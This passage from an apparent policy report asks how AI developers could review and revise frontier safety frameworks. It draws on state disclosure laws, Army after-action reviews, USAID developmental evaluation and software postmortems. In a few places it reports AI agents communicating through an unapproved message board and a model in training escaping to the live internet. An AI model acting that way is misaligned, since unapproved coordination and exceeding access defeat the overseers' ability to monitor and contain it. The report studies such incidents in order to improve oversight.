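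*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect in 2027, and the audits start in 2028. Their value will depend heavily on what auditors have to compare. If they check each company against its own framework, one with a vague framework is unlikely to fail. Auditors could also compare a company's stated reasons for a revision with its internal records, which would make misleading change notes much riskier.

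### Separate frameworks for legal duties

OpenAI addresses its legal duties in its Frontier Governance Framework, not in its Preparedness Framework. California's law requires a company's framework to describe how the company will update it, what would trigger an update, and how the company responds to critical incidents and uses outside assessors.

Together, these duties form a basic procedure for changing a legal framework. Suppose OpenAI learns from an incident that it should monitor research models below its Critical level. It would first assess whether the existing framework is still adequate and whether staff followed it. If it decides to add the monitoring, it would write a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If the change is material, it would also publish the revised framework and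 a justification within 30 days. The next yearly review would be a natural time to check whether the monitoring had helped, though the duties don't require OpenAI to do so.

The procedure is less useful if OpenAI makes the important change in a document the law doesn't cover. In August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, but California's 30-day deadline starts only when OpenAI changes the framework the law requires, its Governance Framework. If the Governance Framework incorporates the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, changes to those parts should need a justification. Otherwise, OpenAI could rewrite them without any legal duty to explain why.

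In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also said it would deal with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, partly because those laws define catastrophic risk differently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over this choice. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the compliance framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei defended both the separate framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility.

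California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. A precise promise, such as testing every three months, makes a violation easy to prove, so a company's lawyers will sensibly prefer wording that is harder to break. Under such a law, Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 could have become a legal matter as well as an embarrassing admission.

A second, voluntary policy may protect some candour, because staff can set ambitious goals without making each one a legal obligation. This seems to have worked reasonably well at Anthropic so far. Since SB 53 took effect, the company has published dated goals, graded itself on them and raised its own estimate of misalignment risk. The law can't be the main reason Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, because Karnofsky was already pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, months before California passed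 SB 53.

The legal duty to explain a change may not cover the document that matters most. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps a little because it also covers statements outside the legal framework, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But a company can avoid misleading anyone by saying very little. The laws do more to ensure that companies leave a dated record than to make that record informative. Lawmakers could improve the record by requiring companies to explain material changes to any published safety policy, and by letting them give regulators a fuller analysis of incidents in confidence.

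## The US Army's after-action review

A law can require a company to keep a dated record of its framework changes, but somebody still has to compare that record with what the company expected. The US Army makes such comparisons in a structured discussion called the after-action review, which it has used after training exercises since the 1970s. Many businesses and public agencies have copied the method, often with disappointing results.

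### From umpires to lasers

The Army used to judge its mock battles largely by opinion. Umpires decided whether an assault had succeeded by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the fighting had ended, the senior umpire lectured the troops on their mistakes. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), a history for the Army's behavioural research institute, describes soldiers who resented these critiques and often had little reason to believe them.

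In 1971, the Army's chief of staff asked a board of officers to find better ways to train units. The board was interested in lasers that could register hits, but these would take at least 12 years to develop and issue, so researchers built a stopgap. Each soldier had a number on his helmet and a telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, he read the man's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, who passed it to a controller on the other side. In early trials, soldiers started meeting of their own accord to work out what had happened. Researchers developed the first after-action reviews for this kind of exercise in the mid-1970s. They also borrowed from S. L. A. Marshall, a historian who interviewed groups of soldiers straight after combat in the Second World War.

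The method became prominent at the National Training Center in the Californian desert, where units began fighting mock battles against a resident enemy force in 1982. By then the centre had expert observers, the lasers and instruments that recorded the battle. Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, agrees with Morrison and Meliza that the method dates from the mid-1970s, although some accounts treat the centre as its birthplace. Garvin adds that the method spread slowly through the Army.

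The Army had to find a way to establish who had shot whom before soldiers could usefully discuss why. Companies revising a safety framework often have to work without such agreed facts, because they may disagree with outsiders, or among themselves, about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### How a review runs

The U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides the discussion into four parts. Morrison and Meliza's fictional example of a tank company shows how the parts fit together. In an exercise, one platoon fails to provide covering fire, so the enemy destroys another as it crosses open ground.

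1. **What was supposed to happen?** The facilitator goes back to the orders and training objectives. The company establishes that its plan required the first platoon to hold a position from which it could see and fire on the enemy.
2. **What happened?** Participants reconstruct the events, usually in order. They find that the first platoon reached its position late. In a formal review, the enemy commander also explains his plan and actions.
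3. **What went right or wrong?** The unit compares its performance with the commander's intent and the Army's written standard for the task. If someone made a mistake, it is better to refer to "the platoon leader" than to use a name.
4. **What should the unit do differently?** The company looks for ways to coordinate covering fire with movement and picks one or more to use in future. It also decides who is responsible for making the change.

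Much of the work happens before the discussion. Leaders plan a formal review when they finalise the training plan, six to eight weeks ahead, and specify which tasks it will cover and who will observe them. During the exercise, observers note the date and time of everything they record so that they can later combine their notes into a single account. The discussion lasts 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon and about two hours for a battalion.

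The facilitator is typically an observer from outside the unit. Commanders try to choose someone at least equal in rank to the unit's leader, but the Army tells them to put relevant experience first. The facilitator asks open-ended questions, draws out quiet soldiers and avoids telling people what they did well or badly, then leaves at the end so that the unit can talk in private. The 2013 guide also allows leaders who took part in the exercise to run reviews, and squads often hold informal ones during a break, using pinecones or rocks to represent people.

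Afterwards, the unit should retrain promptly on whatever it did badly. If it has to wait, its soldiers must know that they did not meet the standard and will have to try again. Leaders must also revise any standing procedure the review showed to be faulty. The Army still treats follow-up as a separate stage in its current training circular. The circular also covers how to share lessons with other units, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

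The National Training Center's resident enemy force, a brigade of about 2,500 soldiers, takes the method further than most units. *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, 2005) describes how the brigade prepares for a battle. The commander writes down the task, its purpose, his intent and the result he wants. Subordinate leaders repeat the mission back in their own words, then rehearse each phase on a scale model of the terrain. By the time fighting starts, they have predicted which actions should produce the intended result in that situation, and they can test that prediction in the battle.

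The brigade holds dozens of reviews in a week, some of them ten-minute huddles around the bonnet of a vehicle. In one battle, it was guarding munitions stored in a cave complex when enemy infantry attacked by the route its commanders least expected. The first lesson was to find and attack infantry while they were still in their trucks. The leaders knew this was incomplete, because scouts would also have to learn where to watch from and staff would have to learn how to aim artillery at a moving target in the dark. They planned to test whether they could find the infantry sooner and whether doing so made any difference to the mission. The brigade considers a lesson learned only when soldiers have changed what they do and seen that it works.

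The brigade almost always beats larger and better-equipped opponents, which Darling and colleagues attribute to its reviews. This is weak evidence that the reviews work, because the brigade fights a new opponent every month on ground it knows well, and practice alone might explain much of its success. Moore, one of those colleagues, had also commanded the brigade. The National Guard unit that later took over its role did well too, but it had fought beside the brigade for ten years.

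### Evidence that reviews improve performance

The Army adopted after-action reviews without finding out how much the discussions themselves helped. Its early studies showed that the new training programmes worked, but according to Morrison and Meliza, nobody evaluated the review separately from the more realistic exercises. Later researchers have tried to isolate the review's effect.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. The only outcome was performance, assessed with measures such as simulator scores, hospital records, and ratings by experts or participants. On average, debriefed groups performed better than comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations (*d* = 0.67). The standard deviation measures how much performance varies.

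The paper presents this effect as a 25% improvement. The figure matches a rise from the 50th to about the 75th percentile of the comparison group, and does not mean that people who held reviews got a quarter more done.

Three samples had unusually large effects, and the results look rather different without them:

| Type of debrief | Effect, all samples | Effect without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|
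| All | 0.67 (46 samples) | 0.54 (43) |
| In simulations | 0.70 (40) | 0.53 (37) |
| In real work | 0.56 (6) | 0.56 (6) |
| Aimed at the team, measured by team performance | 1.20 (10) | 0.55 (8) |
| Aimed at the team, measured by individual performance | 0.41 (6) | 0.41 (6) |
| With a facilitator | 0.75 (34) | 0.53 (31) |
| Without a facilitator | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |

The overall benefit remains, and it is about as large in real work as in simulations. Two of the more specific findings are less certain. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli emphasise that team debriefs help most when researchers measure the team's performance, but most of that advantage disappears when the outliers are removed. The apparent value of a facilitator rests on a comparison with only two samples, totalling 53 participants or teams. Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, and effects were larger for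 subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58).

*Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) tested the need for an outside facilitator more directly. Forty operating-room teams handled a simulated crisis, held a debrief and then handled another crisis. The teams improved significantly overall, and those that debriefed themselves did not differ significantly from those that had an instructor. This suggests that a team with a clear task can learn a lot without outside help, though it does not prove that the two approaches are equally good.

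*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger average effect of 0.79. It included several kinds of training outcome, not only performance, so the higher figure doesn't mean that reviews had become more effective. The method does not always help. *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review* (Cradick, 2014), a master's thesis on student discussion groups, found that it did not improve grades.

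There is good evidence that people get better at a task when they discuss a recent attempt and then try again. The typical debrief in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis lasted 18 minutes, and studies reported about three sessions on average. That is very different from rewriting a company policy once a year. The research does not establish that reviews help an organisation write better rules, or that lessons reach people who did not attend.

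### How reviews become a formality

Even the Army often falls short of its own method. Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews*, observed 40 platoon and company reviews at another Army training centre, some in person and some on video. Some facilitators were nearly perfect, but even many of the best gave so much information that the discussion turned into a lecture. Some relied too heavily on prepared slides and seemed to feel they had to get through them all. These were trained facilitators whose main job was to help units learn, so an untrained manager would probably do worse.

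Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's research on debriefs excluded sessions in which people only listened to feedback, so the average benefit they report is for reviews that met at least a minimum standard. An organisation whose reviews are lectures shouldn't expect the same benefit.

Forms can cause a similar problem. *We train hard so why don't we always learn*, a contributed article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, warns against labelling each observation "sustain", "fix" or "improve" before the group has discussed it. People then rush to the lesson without working out the cause.

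Companies began copying the method in earnest after Shell Oil tried it in 1998. Darling and colleagues studied the results at more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and government agencies, and found that few learned much. At one manufacturer, a leader who had read the reports on a project's two earlier failures sat through hours of a third review before realising that the team was discovering the same mistakes again. A public agency asked team leaders to fill in a questionnaire at the end of projects that had run for years. Few did, and their answers were often too positive to be useful.

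A telecoms company had the opposite problem. Its project managers carefully reviewed every milestone and devised a check to prevent each mistake in future projects, but they didn't apply what they had learned to their current ones. Within months, there were so many checks that the process itself caused delays. A safety framework could cause similar delays if every incident led to another requirement and nobody asked whether the earlier ones had helped.

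Darling and colleagues blame three misunderstandings. Organisations treat the review as a single meeting, which comes too late to help the current project. They treat it as a report for other people, so participants have little reason to expect to learn from it. They also treat it as a post-mortem on a failure, so participants focus on avoiding blame. In each case, nobody has to use the lesson and find out whether it was right. The problem seems to have persisted, since *A Better Approach to After-Action Reviews* (2023) still describes many business reviews as a formality.

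A framework's change note could easily become a report of the second kind, because staff write it for outsiders after they have made the decisions. But staff can also learn from writing for outsiders, as Karnofsky thought Anthropic's staff had from writing the public report on its ASL-3 safeguards.

Emergency services have struggled for somewhat different reasons. Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, compared several large disasters in the United States and found the same problems recurring, including uncoordinated leadership, failed communications and weak planning. Agencies could usually identify these problems but had much more difficulty changing what they did, because that takes money, training and sustained attention after the public has lost interest. They also tended to write separate reports about their own part in the response, although many failures arose between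 agencies. Their exercises often did little to test whether a proposed solution worked.

The manufacturer could have avoided its third failure by reading its own files first. Emergency services have a harder problem, since years may pass before the next comparable disaster, and different people may be in charge by then. AI companies could likewise go years without a catastrophe that tests a given safeguard, and their models and staff will have changed in the meantime.

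### Learning from very few events

The Army's method depends on repetition. A unit can try a new way of coordinating covering fire next week and see whether its tanks survive. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework in 23 months, but the severe harms the framework is meant to prevent may never have occurred while any of them was in force.

The absence of a disaster is also very weak evidence of whether a revision worked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year under an old rule and 0.5% under a new one. The new rule halves the risk, but the chance of a year without a catastrophe only rises from 99% to 99.5%. Even ten years without one would be only about 1.05 times as likely under the new rule as under the old one.

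*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes one way organisations can learn more from each event, which is to examine more of its details and have people with different interests interpret it. The Hugging Face breach was a single incident, but it involved several decisions that OpenAI could review separately, such as letting the evaluation continue on 27 June and restarting tests on 7 July. OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research study the models' behaviour, and it could also have outside groups study its staff's decisions.

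Developers could also learn from near misses, which are usually much more common than disasters. But a near miss supports two opposite conclusions. If two aircraft almost collide, an airline can conclude that its procedures are dangerous or that its pilots are good at avoiding collisions. OpenAI's responders faced a similar ambiguity in June. Their alert had worked and they had traced the activity, which might have seemed reassuring, but they had also found agents communicating in a way nobody had approved. A review of a near miss is more useful if staff have written down beforehand what they would regard as a warning.

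Counts of near misses are also hard to interpret because a company that improves its monitoring will probably detect more of them, even if its models are behaving better. The company would need to track how much activity it monitored and how thoroughly, as well as the number of near misses.

March and colleagues also suggest simulated histories, which means working out what could plausibly have happened if some detail had been different. OpenAI did something like this when it replayed the July incident with its usual safeguards in place. Simulations let a company study disasters that haven't happened, but the results depend on what its staff thought to include. Staff who wrongly assume that a model can't reach the internet may build that assumption into the simulation.

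The paper's most useful warning is that a group can come to agree on a wrong interpretation of an event. In the Army, the next exercise has a good chance of exposing the mistake. A company that draws the wrong lesson about a rare danger may go on believing it for years, and repeated discussion may only make staff more confident in it.

The after-action review therefore suits the frequent work done under a framework better than it suits revising the framework. AI companies regularly evaluate models, respond to security alerts and pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. These activities happen often enough for staff to make a prediction, compare it with the result and try a change the next time. Companies could also copy the Army's practice of having the opposing force explain its plan. If someone gets past a filter meant to block help with weapons, the engineers who built it would benefit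 from hearing what the attacker tried first and why the successful attack seemed worth trying.

Some questions about a framework don't fit this pattern. A platoon has a written standard for its task, while an AI company has to decide what its standard should be, and may find that its original goal was wrong. *Rethinking team learning* (2021), from the Swiss business school IMD, describes the after-action review as well suited to clear tasks but limited where goals are ambiguous or changing. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute similarly describes the method as good for gradual improvement but not designed for discovery and experiment. The enemy brigade questions its own thinking more than these criticisms suggest, because it has found that flawed assumptions are the most common cause of flawed execution. But everyone in the brigade still agrees on what winning a battle means.

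The Army also separates knowledge that should change quickly from knowledge that should change slowly. According to Darling and colleagues, each unit leader develops tactics and procedures for particular conditions and adjusts them with experience. Doctrine, which the whole Army shares, rarely changes, and a lesson can influence it only after rigorous testing. An AI company could likewise change how it runs an evaluation after a single review, but wait until several reviews support the same change before it adjusts a capability threshold.

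However, a company that has relied on something being impossible should revise that assumption the first time it happens. OpenAI's safety case in September assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet, and one escape proved this wrong.

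## Developmental evaluation and the USAID pilot

Developmental evaluation suits people who are still working out what to do, whereas after-action reviews work best when people repeat a task and agree on what success looks like. Michael Quinn Patton, an evaluation consultant, came up with it when staff at a leadership programme in Minnesota refused to let him evaluate them in the usual way. A consortium later tried it at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), where it helped change how one programme worked but barely got started in another.

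### The Minnesota leadership programme

*Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned* (Patton, 2010) describes a five-year contract to evaluate a programme that trained community leaders in small rural towns. For the first two and a half years, Patton would do formative evaluation, helping staff improve the programme's design. He would then switch to summative evaluation, judging whether the design worked and whether others should adopt it.

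When the time came to switch to summative evaluation, Patton told the staff to stop making changes. If the training differed from one group to the next, he could not say what had produced the results. The staff were aghast, because they had learned that they needed to keep adapting the training as the participants and their communities changed. The director said he never wanted a summative evaluation if it meant standardising the programme, and asked whether evaluators had anything else to offer. Patton made up the name "developmental evaluation" on the spot. According to Cabaj (2011), the term first appeared in print in 1994, in *Developmental Evaluation*.

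Patton and two colleagues then joined the team that designed the training, and stayed for over six years. The programme took on new groups, such as immigrants and Native Americans, and the evaluators changed their methods each year to suit the new questions. They never did a summative evaluation or wrote a final report. When the foundation funding the programme had to decide whether to continue, its board instead used the evaluators' records of what staff had changed and what happened as a result.

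Fast feedback alone does not make an evaluation developmental. In Patton's example, police who use fresh data to move officers to a neighbourhood where crime is rising are only applying a method they already have. If they set up a task force against a gang and change its tactics as the gang responds, they are developing the method as they go.

Patton calls the niche for developmental evaluation "small and demanding". The approach suits problems where nobody knows enough to say what will work and key stakeholders disagree, as is the case with AI safety frameworks.

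He also wants evaluators to encourage double-loop learning, and borrows an example from military medicine. Doctors treating soldiers from the Iraq War were saving many of them from blindness, but asked why there were so many eye injuries. It turned out that soldiers thought their protective goggles were ugly. The doctors recommended better-looking ones, and injuries fell. The example shows the value of questioning an assumption, but the doctors did this without an embedded evaluator.

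### The USAID pilot

Social Impact led the DEPA-MERL consortium, whose other members were Search for Common Ground and the William Davidson Institute at the University of Michigan. The consortium ran three evaluations under its original contract and a fourth later.

| Evaluation | Duration | Evaluator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Family Care First, Cambodia | November 2016 to March 2018 | Full time for 15 months |
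| Sustained Uptake, Washington | March 2017 to December 2018 | Full time |
| Bureau for Food Security, Washington | December 2018 to September 2019 | Part time, then full time from January |
| Digital Strategy, remote | May 2020 to May 2022 | Full time, then half time from July 2021 |

DEPA-MERL's *A Study of the Sustained Uptake Developmental Evaluation* (2019) best describes the evaluator's daily work. She helped several teams at USAID's Global Development Lab, which wanted the technologies it promoted to stay in use after its own involvement ended. She sat in on meetings, kept records of emails and conversations, interviewed staff and ran workshops. When she had a finding, she arranged a session where the team could decide what to do about it. She estimated that collecting data and sharing findings was only 10% of her job, and that the rest was helping people act on the findings.

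Researchers from the William Davidson Institute interviewed the pilot's evaluator every month and identified 22 changes that the evaluation had contributed to. Staff learned new things throughout, but their teams changed their strategies only about a year in. An AI company that brought in an evaluator a few weeks before revising its framework should therefore not expect the evaluation to change much.

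### Cambodia

Family Care First was a network of nearly 50 organisations trying to help more Cambodian children live with families. USAID funded it, Save the Children brought the partners' work together, and a "backbone" organisation, the Global Alliance for Children, was supposed to coordinate everyone. According to DEPA-MERL's *Developmental Evaluation Case Overview*, the network chose developmental evaluation because it had many participants and was unsure how its model would work in practice.

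The evaluator first examined what the main organisations were supposed to do. DEPA-MERL's *Timeline of Key FCF Adaptations and Outcomes* shows that he circulated an internal memo of options in April 2017, three months after he started. He documented a need for better coordination. The network also held its meetings mainly in English and centred its work on the capital, Phnom Penh.

USAID responded by restructuring its awards to the backbone organisation and to another body that facilitated the network. DEPA-MERL's *A Study of the Family Care First in Cambodia Developmental Evaluation Annex* indicates that the backbone organisation eventually stopped helping to manage the initiative. Save the Children introduced translation from Khmer, hired more staff to support provincial partners, and helped set up quarterly meetings outside the capital.

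Uncertainty about the funding agreement hindered the work. People did not know how much of the network's structure they could change under it until USAID staff explained the limits during the first five months. Some findings also reduced partners' support for the work, which is understandable when an organisation may lose its role because of a finding. Developmental evaluation is promoted mainly for its timely feedback, but eight of the 12 people who answered a question about the evaluation's weaknesses said the timing of feedback could have been better.

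One participant thought the evaluation had made a necessary change happen sooner. This modest claim is probably right, since USAID might eventually have restructured the awards without it. DEPA-MERL's overview does not report whether more children ended up living with families.

### The Bureau for Food Security

In 2018, USAID's Bureau for Food Security was about to be reorganised along with the rest of the agency. Staff in USAID's overseas offices valued the bureau's information but found the amount overwhelming. The bureau wanted an evaluator to study how its teams shared knowledge and help them build a better system.

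The US government shut down for 35 days just as she started. Baylor, Fatehi and Esper (2019), in *Key Lessons from an Attempted Developmental Evaluation Pilot*, report that she worked from a café, where it was hard to ask sensitive questions, until she got access to the building in April 2019. Even then she lacked a computer and Wi-Fi for a time, and staff often forgot to copy her on emails.

USAID's *Developmental Evaluation Pilot* (2019) describes how the evaluator moved from team to team. In February she joined a group working on sustainable farming, but its members rarely worked together, so there was no real team to join. In May she moved to a unit that supported USAID's work in individual countries. In June the bureau hired an outside company to restructure that unit, and the unit stopped working with her. It also dropped a staff survey she had prepared, on the advice of the bureau's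 leadership. In July she reached the centre where the evaluation was originally meant to begin. Its leaders had no time for her full plan and asked for a list of staff expertise instead.

She found that the bureau's staff liked the idea of managing knowledge better, but they disagreed about what it meant and always had something more urgent to do. They shared a lot by email and had no good process for keeping it. She recommended a shared collection of documents and simple rules for using it. By the end she had produced 17 documents, but the centre's leaders were unavailable to discuss her final findings in September and did not reply when she suggested dates in October. Baylor and colleagues concluded that the evaluation had never fully launched.

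Nobody had both the authority and the time to use her work, which was a more fundamental problem than the bad luck of the shutdown and the missing building pass. Four people responsible for all or part of the evaluation left the agency or changed teams, and others were reluctant to make decisions during the reorganisation. In Cambodia, by contrast, USAID controlled the awards and was willing to change them.

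### Can an embedded evaluator stay independent?

Someone who has helped design a change is badly placed to judge it. In the Sustained Uptake evaluation, the evaluator gave advice on nine of the 22 changes, helped carry out five and made one herself. She acknowledged that her earlier work and relationships would inevitably influence each new piece of evaluation.

Patton told the researchers that evaluators need "skin in the game" and cannot stand wholly outside the systems they study, but should be neutral about whether a change works and offer options instead of recommendations. This is a good argument for involvement, because staff keep responsibility for the decision and the evaluator sees things an outsider would miss. But this approach does much less to protect the evaluator's judgement, because if staff choose an option she worked on, she has a reason to hope it succeeds, however neutral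 she tries to be.

The consortium's arrangements in Cambodia were more useful. Colleagues outside the network checked the evaluator's work and discussed his findings with him. The consortium said one benefit was having somebody to point out when things were getting personal.

Evaluators can also lose independence because staff dislike their findings. DEPA-MERL's *Advancing the Use of Developmental Evaluation* (2020), a study across the first three pilots, reports that on more than one occasion a few people tried to discredit the evaluator after negative findings. This is some evidence that the evaluators were willing to deliver bad news, and a good reason to protect them.

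### Can constant adaptation hide failure?

The Minnesota staff got an evaluation that would never end in a final verdict. If a programme's goals can change along with its activities, staff can say that any goal they missed no longer suited the programme. DEPA-MERL treated dropped plans as neither inherently good nor bad. This is fair, since dropping a bad plan is often sensible, but it makes a wise decision harder to tell from a failure. Outsiders had the same difficulty when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

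Patton's main reply is that people who want to change the world should hold themselves to account. They and their funders should keep asking whether they are living up to their vision and facing reality. He is probably right that they can be harder on themselves than a funder would be. But he also observes that leaders tend to surround themselves with believers, who are unlikely to press these questions hard enough.

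His better answer, for some programmes, is that developmental evaluation can come first, while people are still exploring, and produce a design that somebody later tests in the ordinary way. For programmes that never reach a stable design, staff can at least write down what they expect from each change before making it, and keep the original wording. An evaluator can then report that a change failed even if the programme's goal has since changed.

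### How good is the evidence?

Across the Cambodia and Sustained Uptake studies, the researchers identified 39 changes. They judged that 28 had positive short-term effects, two had negative effects and nine had both. They worked backwards from each change to see what the evaluation had contributed, and checked their accounts against documents and interviews. However, they had no comparison group, and in the Sustained Uptake study the evaluator helped them choose interviewees, although they tried to include people with negative views.

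Most participants liked the method, and 22 of the 26 who answered would recommend it to other organisations. DEPA-MERL's summary puts that figure at 96%, but 96% matches the share who wanted to continue the method at their own organisation. Of those 25 people, seven wanted changes to it.

These results leave out the Bureau for Food Security. The researchers did not trace changes there, citing limited time and resources, and did not survey its staff because they did not count the attempt there as an actual developmental evaluation. The omission makes sense for judging how the method performs once it is under way. But an organisation deciding whether to try the method also needs to know how often it fails to start, which happened in one of the first three attempts.

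Patton thought the bureau needed organisational development to give it clarity and purpose, and that his method, developmental evaluation, was the wrong tool. Facing an uncertain problem is different from working in an organisation where nobody can make decisions. But the method is supposed to suit turbulent conditions. If its supporters decide only after a failure that the turbulence was the wrong kind, they can explain away any bad result.

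Baylor and colleagues partly address this by listing signs that it may be time to end an evaluation, including losing the main decision-maker without a replacement and failing to agree on the scope of work after several months. The bureau never agreed on a scope, so the evaluation could reasonably have ended early.

The later Digital Strategy evaluation adds little evidence. The William Davidson Institute's *A study of the Digital Strategy developmental evaluation* (2021) acknowledges that only five of the 26 people surveyed responded. Its perfect approval ratings therefore come from four or five people. The institute also notes that others have done only a handful of systematic studies of the method.

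Cost-effectiveness is also uncertain. In the survey for the first two evaluations, 52% of respondents did not know whether theirs had been cost-effective. The main visible cost was staff time, including the evaluator's work and support from the consortium. One senior USAID official called having an evaluator "a luxury" and doubted that the agency could afford to hire many more.

The evidence suggests that people with the power to change a programme will often use an embedded evaluator's findings if they make time for them. It does not show that programmes achieve more as a result.

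### What an AI company could borrow

An AI company could employ someone to record how staff use its safety framework between revisions. This person would sit in on evaluation planning, threshold decisions and incident meetings. They would note when a rule was unclear, when staff worked around it, and when a test did not provide the information staff needed.

When Anthropic's staff replaced the sample tests of autonomy in its first policy, for example, an embedded evaluator could have asked at once whether they needed to amend the policy. An evaluator working across OpenAI's teams would have been more likely to connect the separate sightings of the agents' message board, though only if they recognised that the behaviour mattered. An evaluator in an AI company would probably need to know more about the technology than USAID's evaluators needed to know about farming or child protection.

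The evaluator should report to people who can change the framework, which at Anthropic means the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. Regular reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also give the evaluator a way to raise concerns if management ignored them. A sympathetic team is not enough, because leadership was the most common barrier in DEPA-MERL's analysis of what hindered the first two evaluations.

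The evaluator would need clearance from the first day to see unredacted risk reports, test results and incident records, as well as a building pass and a place on the right email lists. They would also need enough time for each team. A participant in Sustained Uptake felt that the evaluator's attention declined as she took on more teams.

Protecting the evaluator is harder to arrange. An outside organisation could employ the evaluator, as the consortium did at USAID, and the company could agree that only its board may end the appointment early. Managers could add comments to the evaluator's log but not edit it. Staff should know beforehand what the evaluator must report, such as a serious breach, and what they can say in confidence. METR's staff at Anthropic already have access similar to an employee's, which suggests that a company can accommodate outsiders, but their job is to assess risk,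 not to study how people use the policy.

The Minnesota staff could change their leadership training every year without breaking a promise, but a safety framework is meant partly to hold a company to rules it may later find inconvenient. Staff could use the evaluator's findings to change how they run a test the following week, but changes to thresholds and commitments should wait for a formal revision with published reasons. Someone who did not help write the revision should judge whether it worked.

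## Blameless review in software companies and hospitals

An evaluator who records how staff use a safety framework depends on those staff being honest about their mistakes. Software companies try to encourage this honesty with blameless review, in which the people involved in an incident explain what they did without fear of punishment. For decades, hospitals have investigated serious incidents with a related method called root cause analysis, but often without fixing the problems it was meant to solve.

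### What triggers a review

Google calls its reviews postmortems. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book on keeping large services running, lists common triggers for them. These include an outage that users notice, any loss of data, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to discover the problem. Teams set their criteria beforehand so everyone knows when a postmortem is necessary. Anyone with a stake in an event can also request one.

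Etsy, an online marketplace, uses a looser test, holding a review after significant incidents whose outcome surprised staff, according to its *Blameless problem solving*. England's National Health Service (NHS) used to have much more formal criteria for which incidents its hospitals had to investigate. *Closing investigations*, a paper on that policy, notes that the criteria ran to almost two pages but focused on harmful outcomes, such as unexpected deaths.

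Surprise is subjective, but it can prompt a review before anyone gets hurt. A trigger based on damage would probably not have led to a review when OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' message board. AI companies could set fixed criteria for reviewing serious events and also give every employee a simple way to request a review of something odd.

### A postmortem from Google

A second chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, in Google's companion workbook, describes a real outage. Google keeps some of its machines in other companies' data centres, and it was retiring one rack of them. Its software erased the disks, but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again to find out why. The software looked for active machines in the rack and found none, because it had already retired them. Because of a bug, it treated the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes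 it had erased the disks of every machine of this type in the world.

Few users noticed, because Google's main data centres took over with only a slight delay. The workbook compares the actual postmortem with a deliberately bad one. The main parts of such a document look like this when applied to the outage:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Impact | Every machine of this type went offline, and service was slightly slower for two days |
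| Trigger | Engineers repeated the retirement process on a rack that was already erased |
| Root causes | The software misread an empty list, and limits on how fast it could take machines offline were too loose |
| Recovery | Traffic moved to the main data centres while staff reinstalled the machines |
| Actions | For example, prevent any single operation from affecting several separate groups of servers |

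The bad version also has a heading for where staff got lucky. This heading would be useful in any review of a near miss, because it makes staff distinguish harm that safeguards prevented from harm that was avoided by luck.

In the real postmortem, every action has an owner, a tracking number, a priority and a checkable end state. "Add an alert when more than a set share of our machines disappears" has such an end state, unlike "improve monitoring". An invented example in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) also labels each action as preventing a problem or limiting its effects. Its table has no column for deadlines, so the team has to rely on the priorities and the tracking system to get the work done. A company revising a safety framework should add deadlines, since its next formal revision may be a year away.

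Senior engineers review each draft postmortem, including whether it examines the causes in enough depth, and Google then shares it widely. The company also warns against rewarding people for writing postmortems but not for finishing the follow-up actions. Twice a year it holds "FixIt" weeks, when the engineers who close the most actions win small prizes.

Three years after the outage, a similar incident took some of these machines out of service. Google says the earlier fixes dramatically reduced the damage. Most framework revisions lack this kind of later check, although this is one case and Google is judging its own work. The company also credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages overall, but gives no figures.

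Even a good postmortem may not be enough. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* that a major outage can happen without any single component failing. On one day in 2019, for example, people mostly could not find places in Japan on Google Maps. They considered the postmortem of that outage very good, but now also want to use safety engineering to find such problems in advance.

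### Why reviews leave out blame

John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, explained the reasoning in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He wants engineers to describe what they did and when, what they saw happen, what they expected and what they had assumed. If they expect punishment, they will leave things out. Managers then know less about how people really work, hidden weaknesses remain, and another engineer makes the same mistake.

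Allspaw assumes that an action made sense to the person who took it. The simplest explanation of Google's outage is that someone repeated a dangerous command without checking it. Allspaw's "second story" explains why this seemed reasonable. Repeating the process was a way to diagnose the fault, and nothing suggested that a command for one rack could have effects worldwide. The second story is more useful because it identifies something Google can repair.

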